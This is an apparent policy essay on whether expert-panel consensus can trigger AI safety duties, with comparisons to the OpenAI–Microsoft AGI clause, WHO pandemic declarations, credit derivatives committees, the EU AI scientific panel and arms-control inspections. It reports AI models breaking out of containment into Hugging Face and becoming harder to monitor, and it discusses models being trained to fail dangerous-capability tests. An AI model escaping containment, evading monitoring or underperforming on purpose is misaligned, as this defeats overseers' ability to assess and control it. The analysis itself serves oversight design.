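Nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10 percent, but this was a different version of the model, probably run with less computing power and on a somewhat different set of problems. The episode still shows a risk in letting a test score decide a trigger. OpenAI wanted a high score on FrontierMath, but a developer would usually want a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities. A developer that had seen the questions could train its model to fail them, and experts relying on the score might then honestly and unanimously reach the wrong conclusion.

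#### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Wang and a third safety researcher, Tomek Korbak, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident, and it has not published the details.

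The researchers' account is longer. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of the company's oversight bodies, gave further explanations:

- Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies, which the company was still developing while the investigation went on.
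- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He believed that senior colleagues supported this, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. It did not do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

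All three denied leaking information to the press about how hard OpenAI's newest models were to monitor. They worried that the company might use the dismissals to end its work with METR or give outside evaluators less access.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company may have good reasons not to discuss former staff publicly, and one that admits outside evaluators needs rules about what employees may tell them. But the dismissals can affect an expert panel even if OpenAI was justified, because evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look. An employee who has read both accounts still doesn't know which conversations with METR are allowed. The researchers asked OpenAI to clarify this, which seems reasonable whichever account is right.

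OpenAI has not given up on outside evaluation, since it signed up its four assessors about six weeks after the dismissals.

### The opposite charge

Critics of the leading companies think the real danger is manufactured alarm. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX and the chair of Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". He had made a similar accusation against Anthropic a year earlier.

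Regulatory capture is when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests, often by keeping out new competitors. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971, and such capture is plausible in AI. A safety case takes a large team to write, which a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily afford and a start-up can't. Rules that require a developer to monitor its users would be very hard on anyone who publishes models for free download. A general pause would preserve the leading companies' advantage. Warnings about how powerful a product has become also help to advertise it.

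A consensus trigger could help leading companies hold back smaller rivals. The leading companies employ or fund many of the experts, and evaluators know those companies' models best. A panel drawn from these people might sincerely find a small rival's unfamiliar safeguards inadequate and approve the familiar ones. Similar suspicions have arisen in other fields, including in the controversy over the 2009 influenza pandemic and over credit events that traders engineered to collect on their contracts.

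But some of the evidence doesn't fit the charge. Researchers with no shares in the leading companies, such as Bengio, had been giving much the same warnings for years. OpenAI opposed California's first major AI safety bill in 2024, which a company seeking regulation would be unlikely to do. The heaviest duties in California's current law and in New York's apply only to the largest developers, the companies that were supposed to benefit from regulation.

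A danger can be real even if a company exaggerates it for profit. Asbestos is dangerous, for example, even though the tobacco industry had an interest in emphasizing its risks.

Sacks's challenge is fair in principle, because a sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. Anthropic partly met it with its November pause. Still, a company that refused to slow down alone might fully believe its own warnings but expect its rivals to carry on. A better test is whether a company supports rules that would hurt it more than its competitors, or accepts a panel it did not help choose.

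### Telling capture from honest agreement

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that an outsider should trust a consensus when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it. That means ruling out luck, shared error and agreement for convenience.

One of his examples of convenient agreement is a 1956 report on radiation by leading American geneticists. Without being captured by any company, they hid serious disagreement about what dose was safe because they feared that physicists would claim the subject for themselves and that the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

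Miller sets three conditions. The experts must share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their terms. Their conclusion must rest on several kinds of evidence that all seem to support it, with no contrary evidence left out. The people who agree must also be socially diverse, including in their financial ties. The table applies these conditions to a panel on AI.

| Condition | Evidence of honest agreement | Evidence of capture |
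|---|---|---|
| Shared standards | Members wrote down beforehand what result would change their vote | The wording is so loose that people with opposite views can sign it, or a member asks for new evidence each time the old request is met |
| Evidence that fits together | Laboratory trials, written tests and real incidents agree, and the panel has a list of every study the company commissioned | The company chose which studies the panel would see |
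| Social diversity | Members with and without ties to the company reach the same view from the same file | Agreement stops where the funding stops |

Expert consensus does not require unanimity. If each of 100 experts independently has a 95 percent chance of accepting a true claim, the chance that all of them accept it is 0.6 percent. A few dissenters are therefore normal, and a company that cites them as proof that the question is unsettled is using the tobacco industry's method, whether or not it means to.

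Miller adds the condition on diversity because captured evidence can look excellent. He imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by different kinds of studies with no visible flaws. We then learn that tobacco companies funded all the studies. The studies have not changed, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation for the consensus.

Even a diverse group of experts can agree on a mistake, since its members can reach it for different reasons. For about thirty years doctors believed that stomach acid caused ulcers, when bacteria cause most of them. An eminent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from antacids taken for years than they could from a single course of antibiotics. The mistake might have lasted a long time even without the drug companies'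 financial interest.

The heart drug case shows that comparing each expert's opinions before and after funding is a poor test for capture, because Morganroth would have passed it. An investigator would have learned more from a list of the people the companies stopped paying, which would have included Winkle, who lost his contracts after he reported an unwelcome result. An AI panel could ask every developer which evaluators it has funded or admitted, which it has refused or dropped, and what each had found before that decision.

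## Contracts and laws that already wait for an expert panel

AI companies rarely let outside experts decide when a duty begins, but some contracts and laws already do. Two of the cases below concern AI: a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, and the EU's AI Act. The other two, in vaccine supply and credit derivatives, are older and have been through disputes over large sums.

| | OpenAI and Microsoft | World Health Organization, 2009 | Credit committees | EU scientific panel |
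|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Has OpenAI really reached AGI, as it declares? | Is a new flu virus spreading in several parts of the world? | Has this borrower defaulted, as the contract defines default? | Is there reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU? |
| Members | Never published | About 15 experts, mostly anonymous until the end | Up to ten dealers and five investors | 60 named experts |
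| Evidence | Never published | Case reports from national authorities | Mostly public documents | Public material, plus company data if the regulator agrees |
| Decision rule | Never published | The Director-General decides after hearing the experts | 80 percent of those voting | More than half of all members |
| Appeal | Never published | None for the vaccine buyers | Three outside reviewers decide if the vote falls short | None if the regulator closes the alert |
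| Result | The companies dropped the clause after six months | A declaration on 11 June 2009 | 142 questions in five years | No alert reported by late November 2026 |

### A panel to verify AGI

When Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, its commercial rights covered only pre-AGI technology, so the companies needed a more exact definition of AGI than the one in OpenAI's Charter. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a press report that a 2023 agreement between them defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. An accountant could apply that test, but it measures commercial success more than technical capability.

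OpenAI's own board was originally supposed to decide when the company had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement, under which an independent expert panel would verify any such declaration. Microsoft (2025) listed the rights that depended on it:

- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
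- Until AGI, Microsoft would have exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its Azure cloud would be the only one to offer direct access to OpenAI's models for other companies' software.

Microsoft's rights to the models and products ran through 2032 whatever the panel found. The provision was a commercial term rather than a safety promise. The panel's decision could have had large financial consequences, but the panel had no say in whether OpenAI could release a model.

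OpenAI and Microsoft wanted opposite answers, because a finding of AGI would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, so for each dollar it lost in payments, it would have recovered roughly 27 cents in the value of its shares, a net loss of about 73 cents. This conflict is useful in a contract because each side has a reason to object to the other's preferred experts. When a company writes a safety policy, the public has the opposing interest, but no one represents it in the drafting.

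The companies never disclosed who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members, what evidence they would see, how many would have to agree or how long they could take. In February 2026 they said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for judging it were unchanged, but disclosed neither. The contract may have answered all these questions. Secret terms can work between two companies that can both read the contract, but a safety promise with secret terms would be nearly useless to the public.

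The panel also could not have acted until OpenAI declared AGI. OpenAI had a reason to declare it, because doing so would save the company money. A developer whose model might be dangerous has a strong reason to keep the question away from experts, so under a safety commitment that copied this clause, the question would probably never reach a panel. The commitment would need to let someone outside the company refer the question to the panel.

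#### How the clause ended

On 27 April 2026 the companies changed the agreement again. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's business, both took the quoted words to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. OpenAI had not declared AGI, so the panel had never had a declaration to verify.

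The companies were renegotiating much else at the time. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute that deal. OpenAI and Microsoft may have dropped the clause as part of this wider bargaining. Still, both were rich and had excellent lawyers, and they preferred a date and a cap to a panel's opinion. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that both described the new terms as clearer and more predictable.

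The rule on research methods, under which Microsoft's rights ended at the panel's finding or after 2030, is worth copying in safety commitments. A developer could promise stronger safeguards when a panel finds a danger or by a fixed date, whichever comes first. A date alone wouldn't be enough, because nobody knows when a model will become dangerous. With both triggers, a developer that delayed the panel could put off the safeguards only until the fixed date.

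### The flu pandemic of 2009

Flu vaccine takes months to make, and the world's factories cannot supply everyone at once, so governments reserve capacity in advance. Before 2009, several governments, including Britain's and Germany's, had signed contracts with vaccine makers. These contracts would take effect only when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic.

The International Health Regulations left the final decision on the declaration to Margaret Chan, the WHO's Director-General. She took advice from an Emergency Committee of about fifteen experts, chosen from a standing list. Governments that had agreed to buy vaccine had no right to challenge her decision. The contracts therefore depended on one official's decision rather than on a consensus of experts, although much of the later argument was about the experts.

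The WHO graded the spread of new flu viruses in six phases. Phase 6, a pandemic, required sustained outbreaks in the general population of at least two countries in one WHO region and at least one country in another. Epidemiologists could check this from case reports. On 11 June 2009, with nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries, WHO Director-General Margaret Chan declared phase 6. She said she expected the pandemic to be moderate, at least in its early days.

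The 2009 flu pandemic turned out milder than many people had feared. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and elsewhere later estimated that around 284,000 people died in the first year. That estimate has a wide margin of error, but it is within the range of a bad ordinary flu season. Much of the vaccine arrived late, and many people did not want it. France cancelled 50 million of the 94 million doses it had ordered. Britain could leave one of its vaccine contracts through a break clause but had to negotiate its way out of the other.

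#### The wrong question, answered on time

Governments wanted to know whether they needed vaccine for most of their people, but the contracts depended on how far the virus had spread. A virus can reach every country and still make few people seriously ill, and the phase system did not measure severity.

There were reasonable grounds for leaving severity out of the trigger. Early reports from Mexico had suggested a fairly deadly virus, and good estimates of the death rate took months. Waiting for them would have made vaccine orders better informed but delayed the vaccine even further. The spread of the virus was a poor guide to how much vaccine governments needed, but information about it was available in time.

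A better contract would have let the declaration start production and a later finding on severity set the size of the order. Britain's break clause partly did this. An AI developer could similarly restrict access as soon as a model triggers a simple warning test, then lift or tighten the restrictions once results arrive from a slower laboratory trial.

The WHO made matters worse in May 2009, a few weeks before the declaration, by removing a description of pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses from a page on its website. It did not explain the change at the time, and critics concluded that it had loosened its definition of a pandemic to suit the vaccine makers. The WHO answered, correctly, that its formal criteria had never required a high death toll, but it is hard to convince people of this after the contracts have taken effect.

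#### Secret members and the Fineberg review

The WHO kept the committee members' names secret, except for the chair's, to protect them from outside pressure. It published the list in August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over. Several members turned out to have ties to industry, such as consulting work for vaccine makers.

In June 2010 the *British Medical Journal* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that experts who had helped write the WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had taken money from makers of flu drugs and vaccines. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticised the WHO's secrecy and the waste of public money on vaccine.

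Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, led an international review of the WHO's response, which reported in May 2011. The review found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions, and noted that the critics had produced no direct evidence either. The WHO had held back from declaring phase 6 until the spread across several regions was hard to deny, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were trying to help vaccine makers.

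The reviewers were much more critical of the WHO's procedures. They thought keeping members' names secret might suit a committee that meets for a day, but this one advised the WHO for more than a year. The secrecy was meant to protect the members' independence, but it led people to doubt that they were independent. The review also criticised the complicated phases, the lack of a consistent measure of severity and the weak arrangements for disclosing conflicts of interest.

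Chan convened the review herself, but the rules provided for one and its members were outside experts. Its finding about the declaration is fairly convincing. The finding is less reassuring about the years before, when industry money could have affected which experts wrote the guidance, even if nobody pressured a committee in 2009.

The WHO now publishes the names of its emergency committees' members. In its 2013 guidance, it also separated the global phases from what each country should do, and told governments to base their plans on their own risk assessments. Many governments had evidently been uncomfortable about spending so much on the basis of a finding they hadn't made themselves.

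### Credit default swaps

A credit default swap is a contract that works somewhat like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if a named borrower suffers a "credit event", such as missing a debt payment. The buyer need not have lent the borrower anything.

Until 2009 each buyer of protection had to notify its own seller that a credit event had happened, and the seller could disagree. Many firms had bought protection from one party and sold it to another, so a single dispute could hold up a whole chain of payments. The industry then set up five regional Determinations Committees, whose findings bind everyone with a standard contract. The fullest account of them is *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), a review by outside lawyers for the industry's trade body, the International Swaps and Derivatives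 Association (ISDA).

A case goes through these steps:

1. Someone with a relevant contract puts a question to the committee, and a minimum number of members agree to take it.
2. The members establish the facts, interpret the standard definitions and apply them.
3. They vote. For the most important questions, at least 80 percent of those voting must agree.
4. If they find a credit event, they may hold an auction of the borrower's debt, which sets how much sellers owe.

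If nobody asks the committee, or it declines the question, buyers can still send notices to their own sellers as they did before 2009. This is slower and messier, but the contracts still work, whereas the invented clause about biosecurity experts had no fallback.

#### Judges with money on the table

The members are financial firms, many of which trade the contracts they rule on. The target membership is ten dealers, chosen mostly by trading volume, and five investors, each of which must meet a condition such as managing at least $1 billion. ISDA (2012) said the high voting threshold was meant to stop buyers or sellers of protection from imposing their view.

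With a full committee, a finding takes 12 votes out of 15, so the ten dealers need at least two investors to vote with them. But seats have been hard to fill, and in 2024 most of the committees had nine dealers and three investors. Under the same voting rule, a finding then took ten votes out of 12 if everyone voted. The dealers needed only one investor, and any three members could block a finding, compared with four on a full committee.

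If the committee can't reach 80 percent, three independent people with relevant experience take over. They consider written and oral arguments from both sides and must decide within a set time. If they fail, a new panel replaces them. This process is a tie-breaker, so a member who loses a vote by a wide margin can't use it to appeal. The industry had needed it only four times by April 2024. One question that went to outside review was whether government intervention had caused a credit event at Novo Banco, a Portuguese bank (GlobalCapital's *ISDA overhaul is grounds for dancing in the street*).

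Under the credit rules, a divided vote passes the decision to someone else, which avoids the deadlock that a high voting threshold would often cause on an AI panel.

The committees are fairly quick. Of the 142 questions they received in five years, they answered about 20 percent within a week and 57 percent within 30 days. The other 60 or so took longer, and a few took several months. Some people the reviewers consulted complained about these delays and how little the committees explained them.

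Most of those consulted who had an opinion thought the committees generally got the answer right. The reviewers admitted that nine of the organisations they consulted were committee members, but they also spoke to outsiders and would have expected to hear if bad decisions were common. It also helps that deciding whether a company missed a payment is mostly a matter of reading documents. The firms now send lawyers to do this, partly to keep their traders' interests out of the decision. It would be much harder to decide from documents whether an AI model gives novices "meaningful" help.

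#### Hovnanian's arranged default

In 2018 GSO Capital Partners, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, found a way to profit from the system without influencing any committee member. GSO had bought credit default swaps, with a reported face value of about $330 million, on Hovnanian, an American housebuilder that needed to refinance its debts. It offered Hovnanian financing on unusually good terms, and one condition was that Hovnanian skip an interest payment of roughly $1 million.

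Hovnanian could afford the payment. It owed the money to one of its own subsidiaries, so no outside lender would have lost money if it hadn't paid. But missing the payment would have counted as a default under the standard definitions, and everyone who had sold protection on Hovnanian would have had to pay.

The refinancing also included new bonds with a low interest rate and a distant repayment date, which would trade well below their face value even if Hovnanian was healthy. That mattered because of how the auction sets the payment:

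payment = face value of the contract × (100% − auction price)

Suppose Hovnanian's ordinary bonds would have sold for 95 percent of their face value. GSO would then have received 5 percent of $330 million, or $16.5 million. If the new bonds sold for only 50 percent, GSO would have received $165 million. These prices are invented, but they show why the design of the bonds was worth so much effort.

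Solus, a hedge fund that had sold protection, sued. In January 2018 a federal judge refused to block the deal. In April the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, warned that manufactured credit events might be illegal manipulation. Hovnanian missed the payment on 1 May. GSO and Solus settled at the end of the month, and Hovnanian paid before its 30-day grace period ran out, so the committee never had to rule on the default.

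If it had done so, fifteen honest members might well have voted for a payout, because the definitions covered any missed payment, whatever the reason. Rules on conflicts of interest would have made no difference.

In 2019 ISDA published a change to the definitions so that a missed payment counts only if it results from, or results in, a decline in the borrower's creditworthiness or financial condition. This closes the gap, but the committee now has the harder task of judging why the company didn't pay.

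AI tests have the same weakness. If a duty begins when a model scores above 60 percent on a named test, a developer can train the model to score 59, or submit a version that is worse at that test than the one it sells. Extending the duty to models that would have scored above 60 if the developer had tried makes the rule harder to evade, but also much harder to apply. Drafters probably can't avoid this trade-off entirely, but they can at least let the experts investigate how a result was produced.

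#### Taking the rules away from the judges

The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees used to control their own rules. The law firm Ashurst says the market has long been concerned about conflicts of interest, because employees of major traders take part in the decisions. In July 2025 ISDA created a separate Governance Committee with the power to change the rules. The Determinations Committees approved the amendments that transferred this power, and the new committee may not take part in decisions about particular borrowers.

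ISDA (2026) announced in June that S&P Global Market Intelligence would become the committees' secretary, build a new website and run the process.

So the people who decide cases no longer write the rules. The industry took about sixteen years to separate the two roles, in a market where every party has money at stake and can afford a lawyer. At Anthropic, by comparison, the chief executive helps decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and also proposes changes to the policy that defines that threshold.

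### The EU's scientific panel

The closest thing to a consensus trigger in AI law is the qualified alert, a formal warning about a model. Independent experts can send one to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. They don't need the developer's consent.

The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 experts to two-year terms on 1 June. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* names them all, including Bengio, former OpenAI adviser Miles Brundage, and Apollo Research co-founder Marius Hobbhahn. Most of the experts work in universities.

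*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* bars panel members from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members also publish declarations of interest. These declarations matter because the wording does not clearly cover an expert whose employer tests models for a developer, a common arrangement among evaluators.

#### What an alert requires

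The standard of proof for an alert is low. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

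An alert needs yes votes from a simple majority of all members, not just of those who vote. On a panel of 60, that is 31 votes. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting no. If only 45 members vote, 69 percent of them must vote yes.

The AI Office must then evaluate the alert and decide within two weeks whether to use its powers. It can demand information from the developer, evaluate the model or request changes, or it can close the alert without acting. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides. The regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for company data, but not when it closes an alert.

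So 31 experts can make the regulator answer a question, but they can't make it act. Anthropic's outside reviewers have even less power, since the company need not reply to them at all. A low standard of proof suits these alerts because a mistaken one would mainly waste two weeks of some officials' time.

Getting evidence is a bigger difficulty. To see a developer's confidential data, the panel needs a rapporteur, a member whom the Commission appoints to lead the task after consulting the panel's chair. At least a third of the panel must then authorise the rapporteur's request. The AI Office can refuse the request if it finds it unnecessary or disproportionate. If the Office agrees, only the rapporteur and two other contributors may see the material. At least 28 of the 31 votes needed for an alert would then come from members relying on their colleagues' account of it.

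The panel also depends on the body it is supposed to alert. The Commission appoints its members and assigns their tasks, and the AI Office helps run its secretariat. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the regulation provides payment only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they would have to investigate a company unpaid, alongside their regular jobs.

#### A real incident, but no alert

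The panel had a suitable case almost at once, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. The AI Office took charge of enforcing the rules in August, and on 9 October the panel held a special meeting about loss of control.

The AI Office then sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, reports that the panel contributed some of these questions. The companies had to say how often their models had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

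The Commission's account of the November meeting mentions no qualified alert, and there is no public sign that the panel has ever sent one. It may not have needed to, because the AI Office can use its powers without an alert and was already asking the questions an alert would have prompted. The more important test will be whether the experts send an alert when they are worried about a model and the Office is not.

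The law may also limit the response. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises reporting by The New York Times that the Act generally exempts tests before a model's release, and that the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. The AI Office could therefore respond promptly to an alert about an unreleased model, but be unsure of its powers and have too few staff to use them.

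### Deadlines, and what a finding is worth

The credit committees are the only bodies here that make decisions routinely. Their members and definitions are public, and someone with money at stake will always ask for a ruling. The WHO also made a clear, dated decision, because its criteria were narrow and one named person had to apply them. The AGI panel had no published members or criteria and produced no decision. The EU has named its experts and set a deadline, but the deadline applies only to the AI Office, so the panel can discuss a model for two years without reaching a view.

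Silence from the current panel could mean that its members are satisfied, divided or busy. One remedy is to require the panel to publish a finding on every major model within 30 days of release, even if the finding is only that its members could not agree. The public would then at least know that the experts had considered the question.

Influence over a decision is also worth more when the decision is clear and binding. Its value is roughly the money at stake multiplied by the change it makes in the outcome's probability. If a finding of danger would cost a developer $1 billion, making that finding ten percentage points less likely is worth $100 million, far more than most evaluators' annual budgets. GSO stood to gain much less from Hovnanian's default and still went to the effort of designing new bonds.

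A developer gains less from influencing the panel if a finding has smaller consequences. A first finding might require only extra monitoring, at a cost of $20 million, and a second, based on further tests, might suspend access. Lowering the chance of the first finding by ten percentage points would then be worth $2 million to the developer. The drawback is that extra monitoring may not be enough if the danger is real, and the developer will still fight hard over the second finding. But by then the panel would have more evidence, and the monitoring would already be running.

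## What treaty verification shows

Arms control treaties usually assign fact-finding and judgment to different groups, whereas the firms on a credit committee do both when they rule on a default. Under a treaty, technical staff collect and report evidence, and a political body of governments judges whether a country has violated the treaty. A similar split might suit AI, because the people who understand the tests may not be the people the public would trust to halt a company's business.

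### Inspectors report, governments judge

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not secretly divert nuclear material to weapons. Under its 1957 statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors. If the Board agrees that a country has failed to comply, it must tell the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, calls the statute "charmingly naive" for assuming that this process would be quick.

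The member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency have never defined non-compliance. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the agency, explains in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible* that its Board mainly considers whether a breach matters for international peace and security. The Board has acted on evidence, or even on grounds for suspicion, without requiring proof. In other cases it has chosen not to find a country non-compliant. In 2004, for example, inspectors reported that South Korean scientists had produced small amounts of fissile material in undeclared experiments. The Board accepted the government's assurance that it had not known about them, and made no finding of non-compliance.

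#### The argument over one word

In 2002, allegations emerged that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities. A report of "non-compliance" seemed to trigger automatic referral to the Security Council, so the Bush administration pressed the IAEA's staff to use that word. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and did not want that finding yet. Mohamed ElBaradei, the Director General, took legal advice and reported "breaches" instead. The Board copied his wording and did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005.

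An international commission later complained that the delay had put the IAEA's credibility at risk. The commission wanted the agency to apply technical criteria and leave politics to the Security Council. Jenkins replied that the Board had waited to give diplomacy a chance after Iran offered to suspend uranium enrichment. He also thought ElBaradei would have been a worse judge than the Board, because ElBaradei openly opposed the 2005 finding.

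This case suggests that technical experts may not stick to technical questions. If they know that a finding will set off sanctions, or take a product off the market, they will find it hard not to consider whether that would be wise. Separating fact-finding from the decision about how to respond makes this easier to resist, but the governments involved still lobbied the fact-finders over their wording.

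#### When the experts and governments disagreed

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board again found Iran in non-compliance. It complained, among other things, that Iran had repeatedly failed to give credible explanations for uranium particles found at several undeclared locations (IAEA, 2025). Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, warned that Iran "could produce a nuclear weapon in a very short time" (World Nuclear News, *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'*). The United States joined the attack on 21 June.

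A week into the war, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said Iran had enough material for several warheads but that he had no "tangible proof" of a programme to build them (Owen and Tobin, 2025, *UN nuclear chief says Iran has material to build bombs*). The Jerusalem Post reported that an Iranian spokesman replied that this was "too late" because Israel had already used the Board's resolution as a pretext. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted Grossi as saying that many people had urged him to report that Iran had nuclear weapons or was very close to having them, but that he had refused because his inspectors had not seen that.

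IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi and Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu seem to have disagreed mostly about how to interpret Iran's enriched uranium. Inspectors can measure its weight and enrichment, but not what a government intends to do with it. Two governments with different attitudes to risk could read the same honest report and reach opposite conclusions about whether to bomb.

The Board was more divided than its resolution suggests. The table compares the June 2025 vote, as DW reported it, with the September 2026 vote to report Iran to the Security Council, taken from the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

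| | Finding of non-compliance, June 2025 | Report to the Security Council, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In favor | 19 | 23 |
| Against | 3 | 3 |
| Abstained or did not vote | 13 | 9 |
| Support among those voting yes or no | 86% | 88% |
| Support among all 35 members | 54% | 66% |

Both resolutions would have passed under a rule requiring 80 percent of those voting and failed under one requiring 80 percent of all members. An AI panel could easily face the same problem. Many of its members might abstain because they had not seen enough evidence, so the drafters would need to decide in advance whether abstentions count against a finding. Findlay had noticed years earlier that support for such findings was falling. He suspected that the evidence had become more technical and ambiguous and that the Board had become more political.

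The September referral may achieve little, because Russia and China opposed it and can veto any response. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since the attacks. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that in the latest quarter they inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station. Western governments complained that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge", its unbroken record of where Iran's highly enriched uranium was.

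An AI evaluator who lost access for six months would have a similar gap. On returning, the evaluator could test the models the company chose to show, but would struggle to find out what the company had trained or deleted in the meantime.

Iraq is one of the few cases where it later became clear who was right. ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that three months of intrusive inspections had found no plausible sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme, according to the United Nations. A coalition led by the United States invaded that month. Its own search found no weapons of mass destruction, and the head of the search, David Kay, told Congress that "we were almost all wrong" (SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*). ElBaradei's inspectors had good access, reported publicly and were right, but they had no power over the decision to invade.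 A company's evaluators are in much the same position if the company publishes their findings without promising to act on them.

### Two ways to start an inspection

Somebody also has to decide when inspectors may look. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. The council may block it only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision.

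The nuclear test ban treaty instead puts the burden on supporters of an on-site inspection, who need at least 30 votes within 96 hours, according to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996).

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| Votes needed | 31 to stop an inspection | 30 to start one |
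| If nobody votes | The inspection goes ahead | There is no inspection |
| Fewest members who can prevent it | 31, by voting against | 22, by not voting in favor |

In the IAEA Board's June 2025 vote, 54 percent of members voted in favor and 9 percent against. The same split would block an inspection in the test ban council, where about 28 votes in favor would be two too few, but would easily allow one in the chemical council, where only about four members would object. Governments might vote differently under another rule, but many of those that abstain would probably do so under either.

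One reason for the difference is that a country can move or destroy chemicals quickly, so a long debate could ruin the inspection, whereas a nuclear explosion leaves traces underground. Another is that a request to inspect a suspected nuclear explosion must rest on technical evidence, such as seismic readings, which gives the council something to discuss.

The test ban treaty also changes its default once an inspection is under way. Inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of all council members vote within 72 hours to stop it. Drilling, which is more intrusive, needs a separate majority vote in favor.

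Neither procedure has been tested in a real case. No challenge inspection has taken place under the chemical treaty. The test ban treaty is not in force because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

The chemical procedure is about as easy to trigger as a treaty could make it, so its voting rules probably haven't deterred governments from using it. A government that requests an inspection may have to reveal how it got its information, invites an accusation in return, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. If the request was abusive, the council can also consider making that government pay part of the inspection's cost. The threat of an inspection may have discouraged some violations, though this is hard to tell.

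An AI policy could likewise require less agreement to investigate a model than to restrict it. For example, any one of several outside evaluators could demand further tests unless three-quarters of a panel objected within a day, while suspending the model would take a majority vote. Weaker evidence can justify a few days of testing because testing is much less disruptive than a suspension. Rivals might demand tests just to slow each other down, and excluding the requester from the vote would only partly prevent that.

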